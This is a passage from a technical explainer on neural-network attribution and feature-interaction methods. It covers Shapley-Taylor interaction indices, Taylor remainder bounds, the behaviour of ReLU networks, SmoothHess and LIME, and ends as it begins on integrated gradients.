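| x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |

The last row shows how the index differs from the quadratic approximation, which gave 0 for the three-way product. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the index is a Taylor expansion at the baseline of a smoothed version of f that is linear in each feature separately. The scores for groups below the maximum size are the ordinary Taylor terms, and the scores for groups of maximum size include the entire remainder. The disadvantage is that each pair gets ⅓ even though no pair has any effect without the third feature. Allowing groups of three would give the triple a score of 1 and every pair 0, but it would make the explanation longer.

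An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, averages the same differences with different weights, and its scores need not sum to the total. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this a critical caveat. For the three-way product, the older index gives each pair ½, or 1.5 in all, when the output is only 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare it with their Shapley–Taylor index on a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The older index gives every pair 0, which they find unexpected, but 0 is a reasonable average. A pair's interaction is +1 when the third feature is absent, since both are then needed, and −1 when it is present, since either one is then enough. The Shapley–Taylor index gives ⅓ because it puts twice as much weight on the case where the third feature is absent.

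They applied their index to a hundred film reviews scored by a network and picked out interesting pairs of words. In a review promising that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed", the negation had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in score. In another, "A" and "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect alone. They suggest this is because "crisp" comes at the start of the review, which is plausible, but they report no test of it. Because the exact calculation takes exponential time, they first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words, then computed interactions only among those. This shortcut could miss a word whose separate and joint effects cancel out.

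### Finding interactions with cross derivatives

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know which features interact, without dividing an output among them. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) defines the interaction between two features as their cross derivative, the Hessian's off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ. For three features, it uses the third derivative, taken once with respect to each. This requires no baseline. But a cross derivative, like a gradient, is a rate, so one has to multiply it by both displacements, Dᵢ and Dⱼ, to get a contribution to the output.

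It also describes only one point. In their example, x₁ sin(x₂) + cos(x₃), the cross derivative for x₁ and x₂ is cos(x₂), which is zero at x₂ = π/2 even though the two features interact. To find interactions that hold across a dataset, they average over four data points: a random one and those closest to the mean, the minimum and the mode. In networks that predict a number, they also replace ReLUs with GELU, a smooth alternative, so that the derivatives exist.

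Checking every group of features would take far too long, so the algorithm relies on the fact that a three-way interaction can exist only if all its pairs interact. From the third order on, it builds candidates only from the ten strongest interactions one order lower.

They trained networks on ten synthetic functions with known interactions, ranked all the pairs of inputs, and scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a true interaction ranks above a false one. Cross derivatives averaged 0.975, compared with 0.92 for NID, a method that detects interactions from the network's weights, though NID did slightly better on three of the ten functions. For three-way interactions, cross derivatives averaged 0.76 and NID 0.08, but this ranking included only interactions that at least one of the two methods had found, so a true interaction that both missed didn't count against either.

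The result also depends on which output one differentiates. The product x₁x₂ has a cross derivative of 1, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, has a cross derivative of 0. Two features can therefore interact in a classifier's probability but not in its class score.

### How many scores can a reader use?

A text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 100 single scores, 4,950 pair scores and 161,700 scores for groups of three. Few people will read 4,950 numbers, and a heatmap has no obvious way to show pairs, which is a good reason to divide the credit. On the other side, MacLeod and colleagues argue that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. The examples above support them, because even for a product of two features, no set of single scores can describe the effects of all the removals.

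A short list of pairs may be enough if only a few interactions matter. Kang et al. argue that this is usually true of language models, and they designed SPEX to find the important groups without checking all of them. SPEX handles about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than single-feature scores did. By their formula, though, an input with 1,000 features takes tens of thousands of model runs. You et al. limit the number of groups to 20 from the start, partly to avoid overloading the user.

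There is some evidence that people can use lists of the strongest pairwise interactions. Lerman and colleagues trained a network to answer three kinds of question about pictures of coloured shapes: which shape is closest to a given object, which is furthest from it, and how many have the same shape. Ten people saw the four strongest interactions, drawn as pairs of boxes, and guessed which kind of question the network had answered. They were right 76%, 55% and 48% of the time, respectively, compared with 44%, 14% and 30% using Grad-CAM, which highlights regions separately. Random guessing would give 33%. People found it harder to identify the object in the question, and even with the pairs they succeeded less than half the time for every colour and only 10% of the time for purple. With so few participants, these percentages are rough.

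An option that takes less computation is to keep the single scores and add one number as a warning of interactions. MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a group of components together and comparing the drop with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. In the product example, the joint drop is 6 and the sum is 12. For the redundant pair, the joint drop is 1 and the sum is 0. For 100 tokens, the comparison takes 102 runs of the network. A difference shows that the group contains interactions, but not where they are. Equality can mean either that there are no interactions or that positive and negative ones have cancelled.

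## How far from the expansion point does a quadratic approximation hold?

The quadratic estimate was exact for a product of two features but worse than the linear one for a product of five. Most functions inside a network aren't polynomials, so one needs to know how far the input can move before the second-order term makes the estimate worse. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) state without qualification that the second-order expansion has a smaller error than the first-order one, in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*. That is only guaranteed for short steps, and ablation usually isn't a short step.

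### Bounds on the remainder

Let r be the length of the step h. The linear estimate uses the slope at x the whole way, so its error depends on how much the slope changes. Suppose the Hessian cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than M anywhere on the way. After a fraction t of the step, the gradient has changed by at most Mtr. Multiplying by r and adding up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

linear error ≤ M r² / 2

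The quadratic estimate lets the slope change, but only at a constant rate, so its error depends on how much the Hessian changes. Suppose the Hessian is Lipschitz, meaning here that it changes by at most C per unit of distance. After a fraction t of the step, the predicted gradient is off by at most Ct²r²/2, and adding up again gives

quadratic error ≤ C r³ / 6

*Cubic-Regularized Newton for Spectral Constrained Matrix Optimization and its Application to Fairness* (2022) contains a short proof along these lines.

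Halving the step divides the linear bound by 4 and the quadratic bound by 8, so the quadratic estimate is very accurate close to the expansion point. But doubling the step multiplies the bounds by 4 and 8. Unless C is zero, as it is for a quadratic function, the quadratic bound exceeds the linear one once r is greater than 3M/C.

A single training step moves a network's weights only slightly, so it is a good test of the approximations at short range. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates the resulting change in loss for the 2019 language model GPT-2. At a learning rate of 0.001 (the multiplier that sets the step size), the linear estimate was generally within 5% of the true change and the quadratic estimate within 2%. At 0.0001, the figures were 10% and 4%. The paper attributes the larger errors at the smaller rate to dividing by a smaller change in loss. This can't be the whole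 reason, because the terms the approximations omit should shrink even faster than the change in loss. Rounding error may also contribute.

Longer steps are harder to bound because nobody knows M and C for a real network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies the quadratic bound to the internal activations of language models and estimates C by probing the Hessian at three points along each step. With this estimate, the bound held in 82% of the cases checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. A true bound never fails, so in the other cases the three points presumably missed a stretch where the Hessian was changing faster. The bound was also loose, with a median slack of 3.4 times in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma.

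### The logistic function at x = 2

The logistic sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a score into a probability. At x = 2 its value is 0.881, its slope is 0.105 and its second derivative is −0.080. If x decreases by t, the linear estimate of the drop in σ is 0.105t, and the quadratic estimate is 0.105t + 0.040t².

| Step down | True drop | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
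| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.612 | 0.315 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.060 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 0.630 | 2.069 |

For a step of 1, the quadratic error is about a ninth of the linear error. For a step of 4, the quadratic estimate is still slightly more accurate than the linear one, but the estimated fall of 1.060 is impossible because the output starts at 0.881 and never goes below zero. For a step of 6, the quadratic estimate is more than twice the function's range, and its error is five times the linear error.

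As x decreases from 2, the logistic function gets steeper at first, and the quadratic estimate overshoots because it continues this trend indefinitely. Its slope reaches 0.585 at x = −4, whereas the true slope peaks at 0.25 at x = 0 and falls to 0.018 by x = −4. The linear estimate keeps the slope at 0.105 throughout, which is too low in the middle and too high at the end, so its errors partly cancel.

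The logistic function's second derivative never exceeds 0.096 in absolute value and its third never exceeds 0.125, so the error bounds on the linear and quadratic estimates cross at a step of about 2.3. The quadratic estimate actually stays closer than the linear one up to a step of about 4.1.

### Why more terms don't rescue long steps

For a step of 6, adding third-order and higher terms makes the quadratic estimate worse. The true drop is 0.863, while the estimates of order one to six are 0.63, 2.07, 3.47, 2.35, −3.28 and −10.18. Adding more terms will never make the estimates converge.

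The reason lies outside the real numbers. The denominator 1 + e⁻ˣ is never zero for a real x, but it is zero at x = πi, where i is the square root of −1. A Taylor series cannot converge beyond the distance to the nearest point where the function breaks down in this way, even if one only ever moves along the real line. This distance is the radius of convergence. From x = 2 to πi it is

√(4 + π²) ≈ 3.72

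Steps of 4 and 6 are both longer than this.

Staying inside the radius of convergence guarantees only that the series approaches the true value as more terms are added. For a step of 3, the true drop is 0.612. The quadratic estimate is 0.675, and the third-order estimate is further off, at 0.850. A short series can be inaccurate even when the radius is infinite. The quadratic approximation of sin x at zero is x, so it gives 10 for sin 10, which is actually −0.54. Getting sin 10 correct to five decimals takes 18 non-zero terms.

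Kim, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Logistic Regression Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, ran into the same problem for a practical reason. They wanted to train a medical prediction model on encrypted data, and their encryption allowed only additions and multiplications, so they had to replace the logistic function with a polynomial. The Taylor polynomial of degree 9 at zero, where the radius is π, gives 4.44 at x = 4. The true value is 0.98. (For x = 6 the paper prints 31.23, but the polynomial actually gives about 170.)

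Kim and colleagues instead chose polynomials that minimise the average squared error over the whole range from −8 to 8. Their cubic is never off by more than about 0.12 in that range, although its slope at zero is 0.15 instead of 0.25. So a low-degree polynomial can approximate the logistic function over a wide range if its coefficients don't all come from derivatives at a single point. *SmoothHess* (2023) makes a similar trade for neural networks by using the Hessian of a smoothed version of the network.

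### Ablation fixes the length of the step

Optimisation methods also rely on quadratic approximations, but they can shorten their steps. Newton's method moves to the point where the quadratic approximation has zero gradient. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) notes that proofs that the method converges need the Hessian to be accurate enough near the minimum. A variant called cubic regularisation discourages steps that are too long for the approximation. It adds a penalty that grows with the cube of the step's length, like the quadratic bound above. *Krylov Cubic Regularized Newton* (2024) develops this variant for problems with many variables.

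In attribution, the step length can't be chosen freely, because the baseline determines where the step ends. With a zero baseline, ablating the whole input is a step as long as the input itself. If all 150,528 values in the image are equally far from the baseline, blacking out the whole image is a step √150,528, or about 388, times as long as blacking out one value. For the same M and C, the linear bound becomes about 150,000 times larger and the quadratic bound about 58 million times larger.

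This is a problem because the second-order term was added mainly to predict the effect of removing several features together, and those removals are the longest steps. For example, at (3, 3), the logistic function in f = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 4) receives an input of 2, as before. Setting one feature to its baseline of zero lowers this input to −1, and setting both to zero lowers it to −4.

| Features set to zero | Actual drop | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
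|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.612 | 0.315 | 0.675 |
| x₂ | 0.612 | 0.315 | 0.675 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.863 | 0.630 | 2.069 |

The quadratic estimate is much better for each feature alone but much worse for the pair. A quadratic correction can also increase the error in language models. On one task, Zhang and Wang found that a single correction raised it from 22% to 47%.

The Hessian also gives the interaction the wrong sign. Its off-diagonal entry is −0.080, and multiplying by both displacements gives −0.72, which suggests that the features are redundant. Four runs of the function give an interaction relative to the baseline of 0.881 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.018 = +0.36. The signs differ because the Hessian entry describes only what happens near (3, 3), not over the whole distance from the baseline to the input. Near (3, 3), the function is levelling off and more of one feature makes the other matter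 less.

Moving the baseline closer to the input makes the approximation more accurate but leaves a smaller change in the output to explain. Deng and colleagues considered baselines that shift every feature by the same constant, so that bright pixels would not get higher scores just for being bright. They observe that this shift usually doesn't change the output.

### Wrong sizes and wrong rankings

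Estimated scores can be the wrong size and still rank the features correctly, for example if every score is half as large as it should be. The ranking is enough for an engineer who wants to delete the least important tenth of a network's weights, but a lender checking whether a higher income would have changed a decision also needs the size.

The size of the scores is also easier to check and correct than their order. One run of the network at the baseline gives the true total drop, and multiplying all the scores by a constant makes them add up to it. In the example above, splitting the quadratic estimate equally gives each feature 1.035, and rescaling gives 0.431, the exact Shapley value. The match is exact because the two features are interchangeable. Rescaling by a positive constant leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

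An approximation can change the order, as in the example f = σ(x₁ − 4) + ax₂ at (6, 6), again with a zero baseline. Removing x₁ is the same step of 6 as in the logistic table. Both estimates are exact for the x₂ term because it is linear.

| Feature set to zero | Actual drop | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.863 | 0.630 | 2.069 |
| x₂, if a = 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
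| x₂, if a = 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With a = 0.2, x₂ has the larger effect, which the linear estimate gets right, but the quadratic estimate puts x₁ first. With a = 0.12, x₁ has the larger effect, and only the quadratic estimate gets the order right, even though its error for x₁ is five times the linear estimate's. An estimate can reverse the order of two features only if the combined size of its errors is at least the difference between their true effects. The estimated order is therefore fairly reliable only for features with very different effects.

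There is good evidence that rankings can stay accurate despite large errors in the estimates, though it comes from removing training data rather than features. Influence functions are linear estimates of how retraining a model without certain examples would change it. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested them on five datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, then retrained the model without each group. Most groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. The estimates were often far off in size, but their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

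The estimates were usually too small, which helps explain the high correlations. If each true effect lies between the estimate and, say, 1.5 times the estimate, a group whose estimate is more than 1.5 times another's must have the larger effect. Koh and colleagues prove that such a limit holds in some special cases, such as removing several copies of the same example, but they also construct counterexamples. All their models were logistic regressions, so the high correlations may not hold for deep networks, which are much more complex.

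A second-order term can improve the ranking too. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) finds that, for a logistic regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, second-order estimates correlate better than first-order ones with the true effects of removing random groups. Its formula relies on the third derivative of the loss being small enough, which is the same condition as a small C in the quadratic bound. C has to be smaller for longer steps.

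## How can a ReLU network have interactions when its second derivatives are zero?

The two features of f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) interact at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, since neither has any effect without the other. The output is 1 with both features present and 0 if either or both are set to zero, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But near (1, 1) the function is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is linear, so every entry of the Hessian is zero and the quadratic estimate is the same as the linear one. With both estimates, the predicted drop in output from removing the two features together is 2, which is twice the true drop.

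A whole network behaves the same way. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is linear. The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the gradient is constant within each region. All the curvature lies on the boundaries, where the gradient jumps. A point almost never lies on a boundary, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

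On the straight line from the baseline to the input, these jumps account for the whole error of the linear estimate. Suppose the line crosses boundary k at a fraction tₖ of the way from the baseline, and the slope along the line rises by Jₖ there. Adding up the slopes gives

f(x) − f(b) = g·D − Σ Jₖtₖ

In the example, the slope along the line jumps from 0 to 2 halfway, so the correction is 2 × ½ = 1 and the drop is 2 − 1 = 1. The sum plays the same role as the term ½ D'HD in the quadratic estimate. But it depends on where the jumps are, and the derivatives at x contain no information about that.

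All this applies to class scores and internal neurons. Softmax probabilities and the loss do have non-zero second derivatives in a ReLU network, because both are computed by applying a curved function to the last layer's output. Those derivatives describe the curvature of that function but not the places where ReLUs switch.

### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

A common solution is to replace every ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve called SoftPlus and then differentiate twice. Integrated Hessians, a method that the next section covers, does this. The formula is

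SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

where a larger β gives a sharper bend, closer to a real ReLU. The slope is the logistic function σ(βz), which rises from 0 to 1, and the second derivative is

β σ(βz) [1 − σ(βz)]

The second derivative of softplus peaks at β/4 when z = 0 and falls to half its peak at a distance of about 1.8/β on either side. The area under it is always 1, because the slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1. Raising β therefore makes the peak taller and narrower, and a point at a fixed distance from the kink eventually falls outside the peak.

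| β | Second derivative at the kink | Second derivative at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 25 | about 0 |

In the example at (1, 1), z is 1 and both displacements are 1, so the last column also gives the estimated interaction. The true interaction is 1, but the estimate can be anywhere between zero and a maximum of 0.224, depending on the analyst's choice of β.

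SoftPlus has a further problem in deep networks, because it smooths each neuron separately and the effects combine through the layers. *SmoothHess* demonstrates this with a network trained on two features, where the correct output is Kx₁x₂ and K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, weighting them equally would give an average interaction of 2.5. As β varied, the SoftPlus estimate passed through 2.5 only briefly, at some β between 100 and about 3,000.

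### Smoothing the output instead

The method that *SmoothHess* proposes leaves the neurons alone and smooths the network's output. Let δ be a vector of random noise, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The smoothed function is the average output over noisy copies of the input:

h(x) = average of f(x + δ)

This function has no kinks. Its gradient is the average of the network's gradients at the noisy copies of the input. Researchers were already using this average, called SmoothGrad, to make heatmaps less speckled.

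Averaging the Hessians in the same way would give zero, because the Hessian at each noisy copy is zero. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, gives a way to calculate the Hessian of h from gradients alone:

Hessian of h at x = average of δ g(x + δ)' / s²

Here δ is a column and g(x + δ)' is a row, so their product is a matrix with one entry for each pair of features.

In one dimension, the slope h′(x) is an average of f′(z) over all points z, weighted by a bell curve centred on x. When x moves, only the bell curve moves, so h′ has a derivative even if f′ has jumps. The weight at z changes at a rate of (z − x)/s² times the weight itself, and z − x is the noise δ. The derivative of h′ is therefore the average of f′(x + δ) × δ/s². Regressing the sampled gradients on the noise would give the same value as the regression slope. If the gradient tends to be larger when the noise is positive,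 h curves upwards.

Earlier versions of this lemma required the gradient to be continuous, which rules out ReLU networks. *SmoothHess* proves that the formula still gives the Hessian of the smoothed function for any function whose steepness is bounded, including every ReLU network.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw n noise vectors and add each one to the input.
2. Compute the network's gradient at each noisy copy.
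3. Multiply each noise vector by its gradient, average the resulting matrices and divide by s².
4. Average the result with its transpose, since a true Hessian is symmetric but an estimate from a finite sample usually isn't.

The gradients from step 2 also give SmoothGrad with almost no extra computation. *SmoothHess* reports that using each noise vector twice, once with its sign reversed, can make the estimate converge faster.

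Step 3 takes a lot of computation and memory because each matrix has d² entries for d inputs. A CIFAR10 image (32 by 32 pixels in colour) has 3,072 inputs, so its matrix has about 9.4 million entries, which is manageable. The matrix for the 224-by-224 image from the first section has about 23 billion. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy also grows roughly in proportion to d, according to the paper's bound. As future work, the paper suggests estimating only the matrix's main directions. Someone who needs only the Hessian times one vector v can avoid the matrix by averaging δ(g·v)/s², which takes about d operations per sample, but this estimate is still noisy and needs many samples.

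### One smoothed ReLU

For a single ReLU, the averages have exact formulas. With noise of standard deviation s on its input z, the smoothed slope is the probability that z plus the noise is positive. The second derivative is the density of the noise at z:

h″(z) = e^(−z²/2s²) / (s√(2π))

At the kink this is 0.399/s. Stein's formula gives the same value. Half the samples have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0, so the average of δ times the gradient is 0.399s, and dividing by s² gives 0.399/s. The shape is close to SoftPlus's, so the two kinds of smoothing are almost interchangeable for one neuron.

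In the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 to each feature gives z a standard deviation of 1. At (1, 1), the smoothed gradient is then 0.841 for each feature, and every entry of the smoothed Hessian is 0.242.

| Features set to zero | Actual drop | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed gradient and Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
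| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.20 |

Smoothing and the second-order term correct most of the error for the pair but worsen the estimates for single features. No other noise level gives a cross derivative above 0.242, although the interaction relative to the baseline is 1.

The noise level also determines which interactions the estimate includes. *SmoothHess* trained another network on two features whose cross derivative was 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. With little noise, the estimate at the origin was about 1. As s rose above roughly 0.3, the estimate fell towards −5. Both signs correctly describe the function, but over different distances, so an interaction from a smoothed Hessian means little without the noise level.

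### How much smoothing and second order each contribute

The main test in *SmoothHess* measured how well each approximation predicts a network's output near an image. For CIFAR10, the network was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with about 90% test accuracy. *SmoothHess* drew random points from a ball of a given radius around each of 100 test images, and compared the network's score for the predicted class with each approximation's estimate at those points. The table shows the mean squared errors.

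| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

Replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad reduces the squared error by factors of about 23, 14 and 10 at the three radii. Adding the second-order term from SmoothHess reduces it by further factors of about 13, 4 and 4. Smoothing contributes more than the second-order term at every radius. Without smoothing, the second-order term would contribute nothing, because the Hessian of a class score is zero. At radius 1, the typical error (the square root of the squared error) falls from 2.2 to 0.7 with smoothing and then to 0.35 with the second-order term.

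The bounds in the previous section don't explain why the plain gradient does badly. By those bounds, doubling the distance should multiply the squared error by about 16. Here the squared error only quadruples, so the error grows in proportion to the distance, as it does when the slope is wrong almost from the start. The linear region around each image is presumably much smaller than 0.25, so nearly all of the step goes through other regions with different gradients.

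The gap is even larger for a ResNet-101, a similar network with 101 layers. At radius 1, the errors were 60 for the plain gradient, 0.033 for SmoothGrad and 0.0069 for SmoothGrad with SmoothHess added. Smoothing reduced the error by a factor of about 1,800, and adding the second-order term reduced it by a further factor of about 5.

SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest average error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius in the main test. This is good evidence that it beats SoftPlus at this task, especially since it was tried with only three noise levels and SoftPlus with more than a hundred values of β. Its error varied a lot, though. On CIFAR10 at radius 1, the standard deviation was 0.43, more than three times the mean, so a few images probably account for much of the total error.

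These distances are also far shorter than the step an ablation takes. If every value in a CIFAR10 image is 0.5 away from its baseline, replacing the whole image with the baseline is a step of about 28, and the test gives no evidence about steps that long.

### When the linear model attacked better

*SmoothHess* also used the approximations to attack the classifier, by looking for a small change to the image that lowers the probability of the predicted class. With a linear approximation, the best change of a given length is a step straight against the gradient, while a quadratic one requires a numerical search for the lowest point within the allowed distance. The table shows the percentage of 200 CIFAR10 images that kept their predicted class after the attack, so lower numbers mean a better attack.

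| Attack based on | Radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Plain gradient and Hessian | 68.0 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 62.5 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

The plain Hessian isn't zero here because the attack targets a softmax probability, but it barely helps the attack. SmoothHess helps a little up to a radius of 0.4. At radius 1, SmoothGrad alone changed the predicted class of every image, but when SmoothHess was added, nine images kept their original predicted class.

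The paper's hypothesis is that the network's behaviour is highly complex over a large area, so higher-order terms make the approximation worse. This fits the previous section's results for long steps. But the attacks also differed in two other ways, either of which could explain the nine-image gap. To save computation, the quadratic attack searched only the directions in which the Hessian was largest, so it ignored any part of the gradient outside them. The noise variance at radius 1 was also four times as large for SmoothGrad.

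### Expanding at a point and fitting over a region

Kim and colleagues fitted their polynomials to the logistic function over a range instead of expanding it at one point. Fitting a ReLU this way gives very different results from a Taylor expansion. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution.

| Approximation of ReLU(z) | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor expansion at any z > 0, of any order from 1 up | z | 0.500 |
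| Best constant | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| Best line | 0.399 + 0.5z | 0.091 |
| Best quadratic | 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z² | 0.011 |

The Taylor expansion is exact for positive z but does worse overall than a constant. The best quadratic explains about 97% of the variance, compared with 73% for the best line. But the quadratic is slightly wrong nearly everywhere, including at the kink, where it gives 0.199 instead of 0. Its error is large far from the data, and at z = −5 it gives 2.7 instead of 0.

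SmoothGrad is a fit as well as an expansion, because by Stein's lemma the averaged gradient is exactly the slope of the best-fitting line under Gaussian noise. Half the smoothed Hessian likewise gives the second-order coefficients of the best-fitting quadratic. In the table, the slope of 0.5 is the smoothed gradient at zero, and the quadratic coefficient of 0.199 is half the smoothed second derivative, which is 0.399. The accuracy test above therefore favoured these methods, as it measured average error over random points at about the same distance as the noise. The comparison with the plain gradient is still informative, but it doesn't show which method would best predict an ablation.

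Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common attribution methods are all fits of a linear model. They differ in the changes they make to the input and in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes. Six of the eight are:

| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
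| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scaling the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Setting random groups of features to zero | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same as LIME, with different weights | Outputs |

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no gradients, so kinks cause no difficulty and it works for any model that one can run. It removes random groups of features, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs that stay close to the original. However, its linear model uses only whether each feature is present, even if the feature is a continuous number. Han and colleagues therefore don't count it as a true approximation of the original function. For f = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is zero whether x is present or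 absent, so LIME gives x a score of zero even though the output rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. They add that, to their knowledge, LIME software doesn't test its linear model on fresh samples, so it could overfit a small number of altered inputs.

One proposed test checks whether a method recovers the model's weights when the model is linear. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. LIME and gradient times input fail because they return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. The test seems a little harsh on these two methods, because weight times value correctly measures a feature's contribution relative to a zero baseline.

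They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over the whole input space. The theorem is fairly modest, since the other neighbourhood may be far from any realistic input.

In their experiments, they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, changing these features should leave the prediction almost unchanged. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and gradient times input were among the best methods. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. The method someone chooses will therefore tend to depend on whether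 they test explanations by adding noise or by setting features to zero.

### One polynomial for a whole network

A fit can also cover an entire dataset instead of the area around one input. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic fits to a network with one hidden layer, assuming the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. For the linear fit, Stein's lemma reduces the calculation to the average slope of each hidden neuron, which has an exact formula for ReLU.

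For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, the quadratic fit explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The test inputs were artificial, drawn from a mixture with one normal distribution per digit, although people find it hard to tell such samples from real digits.

The linear fit's unexplained variance rose sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network learned mostly linear features first and then largely quadratic ones. A network can therefore have a zero Hessian at almost every input and still be close to a quadratic function overall.

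Even the linear fit, which depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional input, picked out directions that mattered to the network. When Belrose and Rigg removed four of them from every image, the network's accuracy fell below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to random guessing, though people could still read the digits. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because it comes from changing the inputs and running the original network.

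The method doesn't scale easily. For MNIST, the exact quadratic fit involves a matrix with about 95 billion entries, so the researchers calculated a starting point under simpler assumptions and improved it with ordinary training. The formulas also cover only networks with one hidden layer. *NN2Poly* (2021) handles deeper networks by building a polynomial for each neuron, one layer at a time.

Another option is to train a second network to predict the first one's gradients and then differentiate the second network. Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan tried this in *Second Glance* (2024) on two datasets, about bank marketing and personal income, with five features each. The signs of their interactions agreed with those of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, in 45.4% and 50.4% of cases. If positive and negative signs are equally common, random guesses match about half the time on average, so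 this result is no better than chance. They present it as validation, wrongly arguing that random signs would match half the time with a probability of only about 0.01%. They also calculated the SHAP interactions for a different kind of model, so even a real disagreement would be hard to interpret.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that explanations of single predictions give no tangible information about a complex model unless one also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. For example, the plain gradient of a ReLU network describes the output exactly within one linear region, but the gradient alone doesn't show how large that region is. Stating a radius and the measured error within it, as in the CIFAR10 test, would at least show how well the explanation holds nearby.

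## Does averaging derivatives along a path do better than expanding at one point?

A gradient taken at the input contains no information about kinks and flat stretches on the way to the baseline. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2017, deals with this by taking the gradient at many points along the way. It moves all the features from the baseline b to the input x in proportion, so that after a fraction t of the journey the network receives b + tD. Each feature's score uses its average slope over the whole journey:

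score of feature i = Dᵢ × average of gᵢ(b + tD), for t from 0 to 1

Gradient times input is the same formula with only the slope at t = 1.

For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, the point on the path at t is (2t, 3t). The slopes there are 3t and 2t, which average 1.5 and 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. The scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. They add up to the true drop of 6, while gradient times input gave 12.

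This always happens, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let F(t) = f(b + tD) be the output along the route. By the chain rule, its slope is

F′(t) = g(b + tD)·D

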